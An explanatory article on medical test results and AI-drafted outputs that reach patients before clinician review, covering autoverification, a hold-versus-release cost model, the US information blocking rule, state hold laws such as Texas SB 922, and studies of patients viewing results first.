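# When AI output reaches people before a human has reviewed it

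## What release before review means

Software now produces many of the results, decisions and explanations that people receive from hospitals, online platforms and lenders, and it often delivers them before anyone responsible has looked at them. Medical test results are the most familiar American case. On 1 April 2023, Jeffrey Reynolds, who heads a family-services organisation on Long Island, was at a stoplight when he received an MRI report on his phone that read "clinically significant prostate cancer likely". His doctor had not yet seen it. In *The diagnosis came before the doctor called*, Reynolds (2026) writes that he spent two weeks searching for the report's phrases online and questioning friends with medical degrees before he saw an oncologist. His biopsy result also reached him before the doctor did.

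The report came through a patient portal, the website or app where patients read their own records (his was MyChart, made by the software company Epic), and was released when it appeared there. Release is the moment an output becomes visible to, or takes effect on, the person it concerns, so a deleted post and a refused loan also have a release. A review gate is a point in a process where a named human must look at an output and can stop or change it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of human oversight in law, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act likewise requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

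### Four orders of release and review

Under review before release, the system holds the output until a human approves it. Such a deliberate delay is called a hold, and doctors also call it an embargo. A hold does not guarantee a review. One cancer clinic in the scoping review *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* told patients that a result was ready once a physician had approved it or seven days after it became final, whichever came first. If the physician never opened the result, it was released unreviewed after a week. Some patients can choose to wait for a review. *Test Results, Open Notes and the Cures Act*, a handout from the cancer centre Fred Hutch, explains how to set MyChart to show results only after the provider has reviewed them.

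Output can also go to the person and the reviewer at the same time. Most US test results are now released this way, and patients tend to see them before clinicians do. A doctor in Greenville Business Magazine's *Unintended Consequences* (2024) explained that most clinicians read lab results at the beginning or end of the day. *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025) found that patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville opened 829,902 results in 2024, 69.4% of them before their clinicians did. These were common laboratory tests such as blood counts and thyroid panels, so the figure does not apply directly to scans or biopsies. *As more patients access health records online, many come away confused* (Jones and Shea, 2026) reported a similar share by a different measure, from a national survey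 in which 68.6% of people had viewed results online before speaking to their doctor.

In other settings, people receive the output first and a human reviews every case afterward. Radiologists worked this way long before AI. According to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a radiologist may issue a preliminary report to guide immediate treatment, knowing that it is probably incomplete. A final report follows, and if it differs significantly, the radiologist should tell the treating doctor as soon as possible, though the patient may already have had the treatment by then.

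The loosest arrangement is release with review only by sample or on complaint. A sampling audit checks a random selection of the released outputs to estimate how many are wrong overall. Review on complaint covers only the cases that somebody disputes, so errors that nobody notices go unreviewed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, observes that however competent the reviewers are, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. The term "review after release" covers both this arrangement and later review of every case.

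Engineers who automate cockpits and control rooms make similar distinctions. The aviation-safety site SKYbrary has a scale of automation levels. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. Above that, it acts and then informs the human, and higher still, it informs the human only if asked. The cancer clinic's seven-day rule is a veto window of this kind.

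### Two gaps

Release before review can mean that nobody has checked the output (a checking gap), or that a specialist has checked and signed it but the patient's own clinician has not seen it (a clinician gap). Outside medicine, an adviser or a case officer takes the clinician's place.

US test results mostly show the clinician gap. The clinician in question is usually the ordering clinician, the doctor or nurse who requested the test and is expected to act on it. A final report is one that the laboratory or radiologist has marked complete, and for a scan that normally means that a radiologist has interpreted the images and signed. Completion is also what triggers release. Hospitals comply with the federal information blocking rule by posting results as soon as they are final, as AHRQ, the US government's health-care quality agency, explains, so patients often see them before the ordering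 clinician does. (Information blocking means practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, the part of a patient's electronic record that the rule covers, unless a law requires the practice or an exception allows it.)

A clinician gap can do harm even when the report is right. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a woman who read her colonoscopy results on the portal, thought they meant she was free of cancer, and told her son, a hospital doctor. Then she asked him what lymphoma meant. Greenville Business Magazine describes a patient who saw a low sodium result and wrongly responded by adding salt to their diet. Both patients needed someone who knew their case to explain the results, and more careful proofreading at the laboratory would not have helped them.

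AI and simpler automation can open a checking gap by several routes. The oldest of them is finalising an output by rule. Laboratories call it autoverification, which *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* defines as a computer's automated release of results to patients' records under rules that the laboratory's medical staff have set and tested. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe one at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Their software stops a result if:

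- the laboratory's quality control has raised an alarm;
- the analyser reports a fault, such as a clot or a bubble in the sample;
- the value lies outside a set range;
- the value has moved too far from the patient's previous one, if that is no more than 60 days old;
- the hormone levels form a pattern that makes little physiological sense.

All other results are released without manual review. In three months of routine use, 43,224 of 57,488 specimens (75.2%) passed the rules. In an earlier trial, two senior technologists checked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that passed and found no errors, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still have been as high as about 2%. So people had reviewed the rules and a sample of the results, but for most patients nobody had looked at the result itself, which means a laboratory result marked "final" has not always been read by a person.

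A reviewer can also sign without reading. The American College of Radiology asks for proofreading, but it also accepts electronic and rubber-stamp signatures, which look the same whether or not anyone proofread. AI drafts make skipping the check more tempting because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians looking for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Remedies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

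People can also receive unreviewed AI output when a human has properly reviewed the original document. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records*, reports that Oracle Health, a maker of hospital record systems, has put a portal on general sale in the United States that explains records in plain language. A radiologist's signature on a report does not cover a paraphrase that software writes later. A regulator can also license a system to act without anyone approving each case, as Utah has begun to allow for some prescription renewals.

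### When a hold is worth its cost

Suppose that a reviewer will look at every output whichever order the operator chooses, and will do the job equally well. Should the operator hold outputs until the review, or release them and correct the mistakes afterwards? Five quantities settle it:

- p is the chance that an output is wrong.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects.
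- H is the harm a wrong output does if nobody ever corrects it.
- u is the share of that harm which a later correction undoes.
- D is the cost of delaying one output, in the same units as H.

Wrong outputs that the reviewer misses do their full harm in both orders, so they drop out of the comparison. The cost of the reviewer's time drops out as well. That leaves the wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, a share p × c of the total. With a hold, these harm nobody. Without one, each does harm H and the correction takes back a share u, which leaves (1 − u) × H. The hold therefore saves p × c × (1 − u) × H per output on average. It costs D on every output, right or wrong. Holding is better when

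p × c × (1 − u) × H > D.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong (p = 0.02), the reviewer catches 80% of the errors (c = 0.8), corrections after release undo 25% of the harm (u = 0.25), and each wrong output does 1,000 units of harm (H = 1,000). Of every 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 16 of them. If released first, those 16 would do 16,000 units of harm, and corrections would undo 4,000. Holding the outputs for review would prevent the remaining 12,000, or 12 per output. The operator should therefore hold if delay does less than 12 units of harm per output, and release first if it does more. This threshold would fall to 1.6 if corrections undid 90% of the harm, to 3 if the reviewer caught only a fifth of the errors, and to zero if the reviewer caught none.

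Waiting can burden people even when nothing visible happens, so it would be a mistake to set D near zero. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* surveyed 8,139 patients at four US academic medical centres and found that 96% preferred immediate release even if their practitioner had not yet reviewed the result. The Sun Journal describes a health system that withheld almost any scan that could in theory show cancer. One woman waited days for a scan result confirming that her breast cancer had not spread. The result contained no error, so the delay burdened her without preventing one.

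W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control, made an earlier version of this comparison for factory inspection. He argued that under certain conditions a manufacturer should inspect either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule that the manufacturer should inspect every part if the fraction that is defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the finished product later. In Deming's example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and would have paid $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even point was 1% defective. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted about $17.76 on each 60-circuit television.

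The hold formula can be rearranged into the same form as Deming's rule: hold if p exceeds D / (c × (1 − u) × H). With the numbers above and a delay cost of 6, the threshold is also 1%. Both rules give an all-or-nothing answer for any one kind of output. The Beijing laboratory releases some results and holds others only because its rules first separate those likely to be sound from those that might not be. Papadakis, who tested Deming's criterion against manufacturing cases, stresses that somebody must monitor the process continuously, so that no batch comes from a period when it was out of control. This condition matters at least as much for software, where a model update that raises p unnoticed would violate it.

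The formula assumes that reviewers check every case, whether before or after release, and that c is the same either way. Giving each order its own catch rate relaxes both assumptions. Holding is then better when p × H × (c before release − u × c after release) > D. If reviewers check only one released output in thirty, the catch rate after release falls from 0.8 to about 0.027, and the threshold for D rises from 12 to almost 16 because reviewers correct hardly anything after release. But reviewing time no longer cancels out, because an operator who releases first saves 29 of every 30 reviews. That saving should be added to D.

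Some evidence from radiology suggests that the order itself changes the catch rate. Even without it, a constant c would be doubtful, because people decide how hard to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts for as long as the checking seems worthwhile. If finding a defect takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it is will typically save about 12 minutes a task but lose 33.5 minutes once the missed defects are counted. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model reviewed briefs drawn from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but an operator who assumes a catch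 rate of 0.8 ought to have measured it. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for use in companies, similarly says that the success rate of human review should be either measured or openly stated as an assumption.

The calculation so far covers the checking gap, but the laboratory's error rate was irrelevant for the woman with lymphoma. For the same formula to cover the clinician gap, p has to be the chance that a patient misreads a correct report, and c the chance that a conversation with the clinician would have prevented the misreading.

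## The US rule against delaying test results

A federal rule makes it legally risky for American hospitals to routinely delay test results, even when the only purpose is to let a doctor look first. The rule applies mainly to results that a laboratory or radiologist has finished, so it matters a lot what has been done to a result by that point and who has seen it.

### From the analyser to the portal

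An analyser measures a blood sample and passes the value to the laboratory's software, where only laboratory staff can see it. Once a technologist or a set of rules has marked the value final, the laboratory sends it to the hospital's main record system. It normally reaches the ordering clinician's inbox and the patient's portal at about the same time. The patient gets a phone alert, while the result joins a queue of other items in the clinician's inbox. US laboratories must also alert the clinician immediately, usually by telephone, if a result suggests that the patient's life is at risk.

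Scans take longer, and more people see them before the final report is signed. The images go into the hospital's archive within minutes, and the treating doctors can often open them before a radiologist has. In a teaching hospital, a trainee radiologist may write a preliminary report overnight for the emergency department. Patients normally see nothing until a senior radiologist signs the final report. Biopsies work similarly, except that a pathologist examines the tissue and signs the report.

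| Stage | Who can see the result | Who has looked at it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser has measured a blood sample | Laboratory staff | Possibly nobody |
| Rules have marked the value final | Ordering clinician and patient | Nobody |
| Technologist has marked the value final | Ordering clinician and patient | The technologist |
| Scanner has stored the images | Radiology staff, often the treating doctors | The technologist who took them |
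| Trainee or software has drafted a report | Radiology staff, often the treating doctors | The trainee, or nobody if software wrote it |
| Radiologist has signed the report | Treating doctors and patient | The radiologist |

Autoverification, the release of laboratory results by rule, is ordinary practice in high-volume laboratories, and the share released this way can be much higher than the Beijing hospital's 75%. Krasowski and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, describe an American laboratory that raised its share from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The rate was highest for the tests that doctors order most, such as the basic metabolic panel of sodium, potassium, glucose and five other measurements. The software even finalised most critical values. Staff still handled some drug levels by hand, mainly because those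 samples needed manual dilution. The 75% and 99.5% figures each come from a single laboratory that had spent months or years working on its rules, so neither is a national average.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many US laboratories, requires a laboratory's director to approve autoverification. Staff must validate the rules before using them, test them again after any change that could affect them, and be able to switch them off quickly. To validate the rules, staff typically feed in results just inside and just outside each limit and confirm that the software stops the right ones. They may also compare the software's decisions with their own, as the two technologists in Beijing did.

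Such tests show that the rules work as written, but they do little about errors that produce a normal-looking number. If a nurse puts one healthy patient's label on another healthy patient's tube, the value will pass every range check. Only a comparison with the patient's earlier results might expose the mistake, and the Beijing laboratory skips that comparison if the earlier result is more than 60 days old. A technologist who looked at the same number would probably miss the error too. The best argument for autoverification is that holding results for human review gains almost nothing when reviewers would almost never catch the error.

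### How the law treats a delay

Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, partly because hospitals and software companies had not been sharing records. The Act made sharing the norm and let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) define reasonable exceptions. The department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote the detailed rule in 2020. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as 45 CFR Part 171.

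The rule took effect on 5 April 2021. Until 5 October 2022, it covered only the electronic health information (EHI) in a national standard set of data (ONC, 2021), and since then it has covered all EHI. The standard set already included laboratory values and the text of imaging and pathology reports, so the big change for test results came in April 2021.

ONC's *Information Blocking*, the office's overview of the rule, gives the elements of a violation. For a hospital that delays a result, they come down to six questions:

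1. Does the rule cover the organisation? It applies to health-care providers, developers of certified record software, and the networks that exchange records.
2. Is the information EHI?
3. Is the practice likely to interfere with somebody's access to the information, or with its exchange or use?
4. Does a law require the practice?
5. Does one of the rule's exceptions cover it?
6. Did the provider know that the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere?

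The last question makes the rule less strict for hospitals than for software companies, which are liable even if they only should have known that a practice would interfere. A provider that fits no exception does not automatically break the rule, because regulators judge such cases on their facts.

The rule does not set a number of hours or require a hospital to send results that nobody has asked for. Official guidance is that a provider must respond promptly once a patient asks, and that in practice the patient might be able to see a result at the same time as the ordering clinician. Hospitals cannot easily separate patients who have asked from those who have not, so most post results automatically for everyone.

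Patients also have a right to copies of their records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that a new rule gives providers 15 days to comply with a request. A hospital would be unwise to treat this as permission to hold every result for 15 days, because the rule against delaying results still applies.

According to ONC guidance quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, an organisation would likely be interfering if its policy delayed laboratory results "for any period of time" so that the ordering clinician could review them or tell the patient in person. A short hold is therefore no safer in principle than a long one. But the guidance covers only interference, the third question on the list, and does not settle whether a particular hospital knew that its policy was unreasonable. It also addresses policies for whole classes of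 results, not a doctor's decision to delay one result for one patient.

The guidance treats the two gaps differently. A laboratory that reruns a suspicious sample is closing a checking gap, and it can do so before it marks the result final. A hospital that waits for the patient's own doctor is closing a clinician gap, usually after the result is final, and ONC considers this delay likely to be interference. A hospital can therefore apparently do as much genuine checking as it likes before it marks a result final. If it merely postponed the "final" mark until the doctor was free, a regulator would probably still treat that as waiting for the doctor, though ONC's guidance on delays does not describe that case.

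Under the rule's Preventing Harm Exception, a provider must reasonably believe that withholding the information will substantially reduce a risk of harm, and must withhold no more than necessary. When patients seek their own results, the harm must be a danger to someone's life or physical safety. Distress is not enough to justify a delay. The risk must also either be determined individually by a licensed professional who has treated the patient, or arise from data that are known or reasonably suspected to be wrong, for example because they belong to someone else. According to Reed Smith, ONC stated in 2020 that a general delay for clinician review does not qualify.

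An oncologist could therefore use the exception if she fears that a particular patient will attempt suicide on reading a biopsy report, but an oncology department could not use it just because it expects many patients to be frightened. The provision on faulty data requires a suspicion about the data in question, so a hospital that knows only that its AI software errs in 2% of cases would have trouble using it to withhold all of the software's results.

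HHS's inspector general investigates alleged violations. Software developers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Providers instead face "disincentives", which HHS tied to Medicare payments in 2024. A hospital can lose three quarters of its annual increase in Medicare rates, a loss HHS estimated at a median of about $394,000. Clinicians can score zero in one of the categories that determine their Medicare payments, and HHS can bar providers from a programme that rewards groups of doctors and hospitals for saving Medicare money. It may also publish offenders' names and what they did. With penalties this large, few hospital lawyers would recommend holding all results because regulators might find the delay reasonable.

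### State laws that require a hold

Several states have nonetheless passed laws meant to keep patients from learning of cancer from a screen. These laws are permitted under the fourth question because a delay required by law is not information blocking, and the 2020 rule's preamble includes state statutes among the laws that can require a delay.

Texas's SB 922 took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies to pathology and radiology reports with a reasonable likelihood of showing a malignancy, and to tests that may reveal a genetic marker. According to Reed Smith, providers may not disclose these results electronically until the third calendar day after they become final. Doctors may still telephone patients in the meantime, and the law is meant to give them time to do so.

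People often describe this as a 72-hour hold, but the rule counts calendar days, so the wait can be shorter. If a pathologist signs a report at 11 p.m. on Monday, it can be released when the third calendar day begins, at midnight on Wednesday night, only 49 hours later. A report signed at 1 a.m. on Monday would wait 71 hours. A report signed on Friday evening can appear just after midnight on Sunday night, before the doctor has had a working day to review it.

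Kentucky's HB 529, passed in 2022, covers similar results but delays them for 72 hours after they are finalised. A report signed at 6 p.m. on Friday would stay off the portal until 6 p.m. on Monday, which leaves the doctor one working day. The provider can have it released earlier, for instance after speaking to the patient. As in Texas, the delay allows time for a conversation, but the report is released automatically when the time expires, even if no conversation has taken place.

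California's SB 1419, also from 2022, extended an existing law on sensitive laboratory results to scans that reveal a new or recurrent malignancy. Providers may not disclose such a result electronically unless the patient has asked for electronic disclosure, a health professional has first discussed the result with the patient, and the professional considers electronic disclosure appropriate. This is much closer to a review gate than the other two laws are, because a specified person has to act before release. But if the professional never calls, the report may never be released, a risk the Texas and Kentucky laws avoid by limiting how long a report can be held.

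"Required by law" protects a hospital only while state law requires the delay. Reed Smith warns that the federal rule applies in full once the statutory period ends. If the Texas period is counted in calendar days, a hospital that uses a 72-hour timer would hold some reports almost a day longer than the statute requires. Those extra hours would need a separate justification, as would any delay that state law permits but does not require. It is doubtful that a regulator would pursue a few extra hours, because a provider violates the rule only if it knows its practice is unreasonable.

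Choosing which results to hold raises a similar problem. Software can easily hold every CT scan, but many have nothing to do with cancer. A hospital that held them all would probably go beyond what the Texas law requires and repeat the sweeping hold that the Sun Journal described. A narrower filter has to predict which reports are likely to show a malignancy. California's test depends on what the scan has actually revealed, so a person or software must read the report before the hospital can know whether the hold applies.

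### Patients who would rather wait

A state hold delays certain kinds of results for every patient, including those who want them at once, as a large majority of patients said they did in surveys. An alternative is to let each patient choose. In August 2024, HHS proposed a Requestor Preferences Exception to the information blocking rule, which would have protected providers who honoured a patient's request to limit or delay access. A patient could have asked, for example, to see nothing in the portal until the doctor had reviewed it.

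The American College of Radiology supported the idea but worried that people could interpret one of the proposal's conditions, a ban on "improper encouragement or inducement" by the provider, in different ways. As Reed Smith recounts, the college asked HHS to confirm that staff could routinely ask patients a standard question about their preferences, for instance on the check-in form.

The radiologists had a practical reason to ask. If staff may record a preference only when a patient volunteers one, the exception will mostly help patients who already know that the portal can show a cancer diagnosis before the doctor calls. But a clinic that dislikes immediate release could word the question so that nearly everyone agrees to wait, which would in effect restore the blanket hold. A neutral question that offers a real choice, asked before the test, would address both concerns fairly well.

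HHS never adopted the exception. McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* reports that HHS left several of its August 2024 proposals out of the final rules issued at the end of the Biden administration, and withdrew the remaining ones on 29 December 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* explains that a withdrawn proposal has no legal weight and that the agency would have to start again to adopt one. In February 2026, the American College of Radiology nevertheless urged HHS to write the exception into the regulations, so that providers could be confident about releasing results when their patients wanted them.

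Patients can still ask to wait, and providers can still agree. Guidance from 2022 covers such requests, and the college itself told HHS that it was helpful. A setting like the one Fred Hutch offers in MyChart therefore has some official support. But guidance lacks the force of a regulation, and Reed Smith points out that the 2022 text approvingly cites the earlier warning against organisational delays. An existing privacy exception covers a patient's request not to share information, but it mainly concerns keeping information from third parties, not when patients see their own. A provider who honours an individual patient's wish to wait probably runs little risk. The withdrawal matters more for a hospital that wants to ask every patient routinely, the practice on which the radiologists had sought certainty.

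### When a draft becomes part of the record

Under ONC's guidance, whether unfinished data should be disclosed depends on the circumstances. Draft clinical notes and laboratory results awaiting confirmation, for example, may not be appropriate to disclose until they are finalised. But if a provider uses such data to make health-care decisions about an individual, ONC considers them part of the "designated record set", the records that patients have a right to access under HIPAA. That makes them EHI, whether or not anyone has signed them.

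Suppose an emergency department has software that drafts reports on X-rays. At 2 a.m. it drafts a report that describes no fracture, and no radiologist will read the image before morning. The emergency doctor relies on the draft and sends the patient home. An hour later, the patient asks the hospital for the report. The guidance dates from January 2021 and does not mention AI, so applying it to this patient requires several inferences.

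Before the doctor uses the draft, the hospital has a fairly strong case for withholding it. An unsigned radiology draft closely resembles the draft notes that ONC gives as an example, even though software wrote it.

Once the doctor relies on the draft, it has probably become EHI. ONC's test depends on how a provider uses the data, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone signed it, so a trainee's preliminary report would also qualify. It is harder to establish whether the doctor used the draft. Glancing at it but deciding from the images may not count as "use", and hospital records will rarely show whether that is what happened.

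A broader reading would make that question unnecessary. Under HHS's HIPAA guidance, the designated record set includes records used to make decisions about any individuals, even if nobody used them for the person asking. In a department where doctors routinely act on AI drafts, every draft might then be EHI, including those that no doctor opened. ONC's wording on drafts is narrower because it refers to decisions about "an individual". It is unsettled which reading should govern AI drafts.

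The hospital doesn't have to post the draft automatically just because it is EHI, but this patient has asked for it, so a refusal could count as interference unless an exception applies. No exception covers documents merely because they are unsigned. The harm exception would require an individual judgment of physical danger, or a reason to suspect an error in this draft. Another exception covers information that a provider cannot separate from other information. Ropes & Gray's *Biden Administration Finalizes Its Last Changes to Health Data Interoperability* (2025) explains that this exception applies only if the law forbids the provider to release the other information or certain exceptions allow the provider to withhold it, so an awkward software design would not be enough.

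State laws that delay results also fit this case badly. Texas and Kentucky start the delay when a report becomes final, and this one is still a draft. If the draft described a likely tumour instead of an intact bone, a hospital could argue that a law delaying the final report must also delay its draft. That argument is sensible, but neither state wrote its statute with AI drafts in mind.

The remaining question is what the provider knows. A hospital that asks a patient to wait a few hours for a radiologist to confirm the report can easily defend the delay as reasonable, so a penalty seems unlikely. Its position would be weaker if the radiologist found a fracture in the morning and the hospital then replaced the draft and refused to disclose the original. By then the draft would be the best evidence of why the doctor sent the patient home, and the hospital could no longer say it was waiting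 for confirmation.

If this analysis is right, a patient has a claim to see a draft once a doctor acts on it, which may be well before a radiologist has checked it. A hospital that wants patients to see only signed reports would also have to withhold drafts from the doctors treating them, and would lose the speed that made the drafts useful at night. Otherwise, it should be ready to show patients the draft their doctor relied on, clearly labeled as not confirmed by a radiologist.

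### HTI-5 and access by autonomous AI

On the day HHS withdrew the preference exception, it published a new proposal, HTI-5. Most of it concerned the federal certification of record software. The rest would have changed the information blocking rule, partly by narrowing an exception for requests that a provider cannot feasibly meet. It would also have defined "access" and "use" to cover automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems" (quoted in Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*).

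HHS released the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026 without the changes to information blocking. It amends Parts 170 and 172 of the regulations but not Part 171, so the rules on delaying results are the same as before. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed the decision and described it as a deferral to allow more time for consideration. The proposed wording on autonomous AI has no legal force, but unlike the preference exception, it has not been withdrawn.

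HTI-5 changes what hospitals can learn about some of their AI tools. Since January 2025, makers of certified record software have had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert, including how the developer validated it and its known limits. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams who choose and monitor software. Those teams will now have to demand the information in their contracts. A hospital that cannot get a tool's error rate from the vendor will have to measure it before deciding whether it can safely release the output unreviewed.

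The deferred wording would matter most for patients who have an AI agent collect their records. If a hospital let patients sign in to see a result but blocked the software they had authorised to fetch it, the proposal would have made it easier to call the block an interference. Existing law may already support that reading. Reed Smith describes the change as a clarification, and Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC had also recently issued guidance on access by automated technologies.

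An AI agent that checks the patient portal every minute could retrieve a biopsy report as soon as the pathologist signed it and have an explanation ready when the patient woke up. Nobody would have reviewed the explanation, and the hospital might not know it existed. A state hold would still delay the report for both the agent and the patient, because it restricts electronic disclosure by any route. In states without one, a hospital could require human review of its own AI explanations but would have no control over those that patients get elsewhere.

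## What happened when patients saw results first

Patients generally welcome immediate access to routine results, but opinion is divided about cancer and other life-changing results. Researchers have barely studied whether seeing results first affects patients' health.

### How many patients look first

The national figure of 68.6% for patients who look first comes from the 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey, the National Cancer Institute's survey of a representative sample of US adults. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026) reproduces the analysis, which appeared in JAMA Network Open. The analysis covers 4,982 people who had a medical test in the past year and whose provider had offered them online access to their records. Of those who looked first, 34.9% said they understood "very well" what the results showed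 and what they meant for their care, 31.7% said "well", 26.8% "fairly well" and 6.6% "poorly". The sample represents about 175 million adults, so the 6.6% of those who looked first amounts to nearly 8 million people.

In *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) report different shares from the same survey depending on whom they count. Of everyone with a recent test, including those who never use a portal, 58% had looked at results first. Of those who had used their portal during the year, 76% had. These figures count anyone who looked first at least once in the past year, so they don't show how often people did it.

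Patients rated their own understanding, so a patient who confidently misread a result would give a high rating. The woman who thought her colonoscopy had cleared her of cancer might well have answered "very well" before she spoke to her son. The systematic review *Communicating blood test results in primary care* describes patients who could not tell whether a result was normal, or who did not understand the word "negative".

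Richwine and colleagues contrast the 66% of patients who understood their results with the 89% who said their clinicians explained things clearly during visits. Part of that gap comes from the cutoffs, which counted "fairly well" as not understanding but "usually" as explaining clearly. If "fairly well" counted as understanding, the share who understood their portal results would be about 93%. The differences between patients are harder to explain this way. Of those most comfortable with digital technology, 77% understood their results, compared with 53% of those least comfortable.

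### What ending a hold changed

Until January 2022, the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, kept scan reports off its patient portal for 36 hours after they were final. In *Patient Access of Their Radiology Reports Before and After Implementation*, Pollock, Petty and colleagues (2024) compared the year before the change with the year after, using data on 1,188,692 outpatient examinations of 388,921 patients at three campuses.

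| Measure | With the 36-hour hold | With immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from final report to release | 36.0 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Median time from release to the patient's first look | 8.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median time from final report to the patient's first look | 45.0 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Reports that the patient opened at all | 77.5% | 80.4% |
| Reports that the patient opened before the ordering clinician | 18.5% | 44.0% |

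Even with a head start of a day and a half, clinicians opened nearly one report in five after the patient had. The hold seems to have changed who looked first in about a quarter of cases (44.0% minus 18.5%) and only delayed the rest. The study had no comparison group, so other changes between 2021 and 2022 could account for some of the difference. The figures also cover only who opened the report first. A clinician may have heard the finding by telephone without opening the report, or opened it and never called the patient.

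Because the hold lasted 36 hours, a report signed at 2 p.m. on Monday would have reached the portal at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, when most patients were asleep. This probably helps explain why patients took longer to open reports after release while the hold was in force. A hold of 24 or 48 hours would have avoided the problem.

When reports are released without a hold, a doctor who wants to speak to the patient first has to be quick. Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, looked only at reports that patients opened within a day of release. Outpatients typically opened theirs 1.1 hours after release, and patients in hospital or in the emergency department typically opened theirs after 2.8 hours.

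Vanderbilt's earlier holds were longer, at one, three, seven or fourteen days depending on the sensitivity of the test. The hospital ended them for adults on 20 January 2021. Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*, examined 3.2 million results from the start of 2020 to April 2021. After the change, patients saw 40.3% of the kinds of results the hospital used to delay before their clinicians did, up from 10.4%. The median number of messages patients sent within six hours of viewing such a result rose from 77.5 to 146 a day.

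That near doubling, the usual evidence that immediate release burdens clinicians, is weaker evidence than it looks. The period after the change lasted less than three months, and the period before it included the early pandemic, when many people put off routine care. The researchers did not read the messages, so they could not separate questions from frightened patients from requests for an appointment. Clinicians elsewhere did report more work. In *Immediate Radiology Report Access*, a survey of clinicians whose hospital had ended a hold on scan reports, 195 of the 249 respondents had heard from patients about the reports, and 165 said that such calls had increased. But only those 249 replied out of 4,671 people sent the survey, and people with a complaint were probably the most likely to reply.

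### What patients say they want

*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, the survey most favourable to immediate release, found 96% support among patients at four academic medical centres. Support was almost as high (95.3%) among those whose own results had not been normal. But 16.5% of these patients felt more worried after looking at their results, compared with 5.0% of patients with normal results.

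The sample leaned towards people who would like the portal. It included only people who had already used one to look at results. Only 18.8% of those who received the survey answered it. Three of the four centres recruited from lists of patients who had agreed to take part in research, and just over a third of respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate. Less privileged patients may feel much the same, though. In interviews for *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, patients from a low-income, minority community generally liked getting results faster, and many found waiting for a clinician's call more stressful than the result itself.

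*Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier survey by checking Vanderbilt's records to confirm that patients had viewed their results. Of 13,898 such patients, 28.0% recalled being at least somewhat anxious while they waited, and 4.6% became more anxious after looking. Most (88.3%) planned to look at their next results right away, including 79.5% of those whose anxiety had increased. The response rate was again about a fifth, and patients described their earlier anxiety only after they knew the result.

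Unlike the earlier survey, this one found no clear link between abnormal results and greater anxiety. This is probably because the earlier researchers asked patients whether their results were normal, while Suresh and colleagues checked the record. Laboratories flag many trivial deviations, and two thirds of the Vanderbilt patients had at least one abnormal result. However, patients who had a test that could diagnose cancer had 55% higher odds of becoming more anxious (95% confidence interval 13% to 110%).

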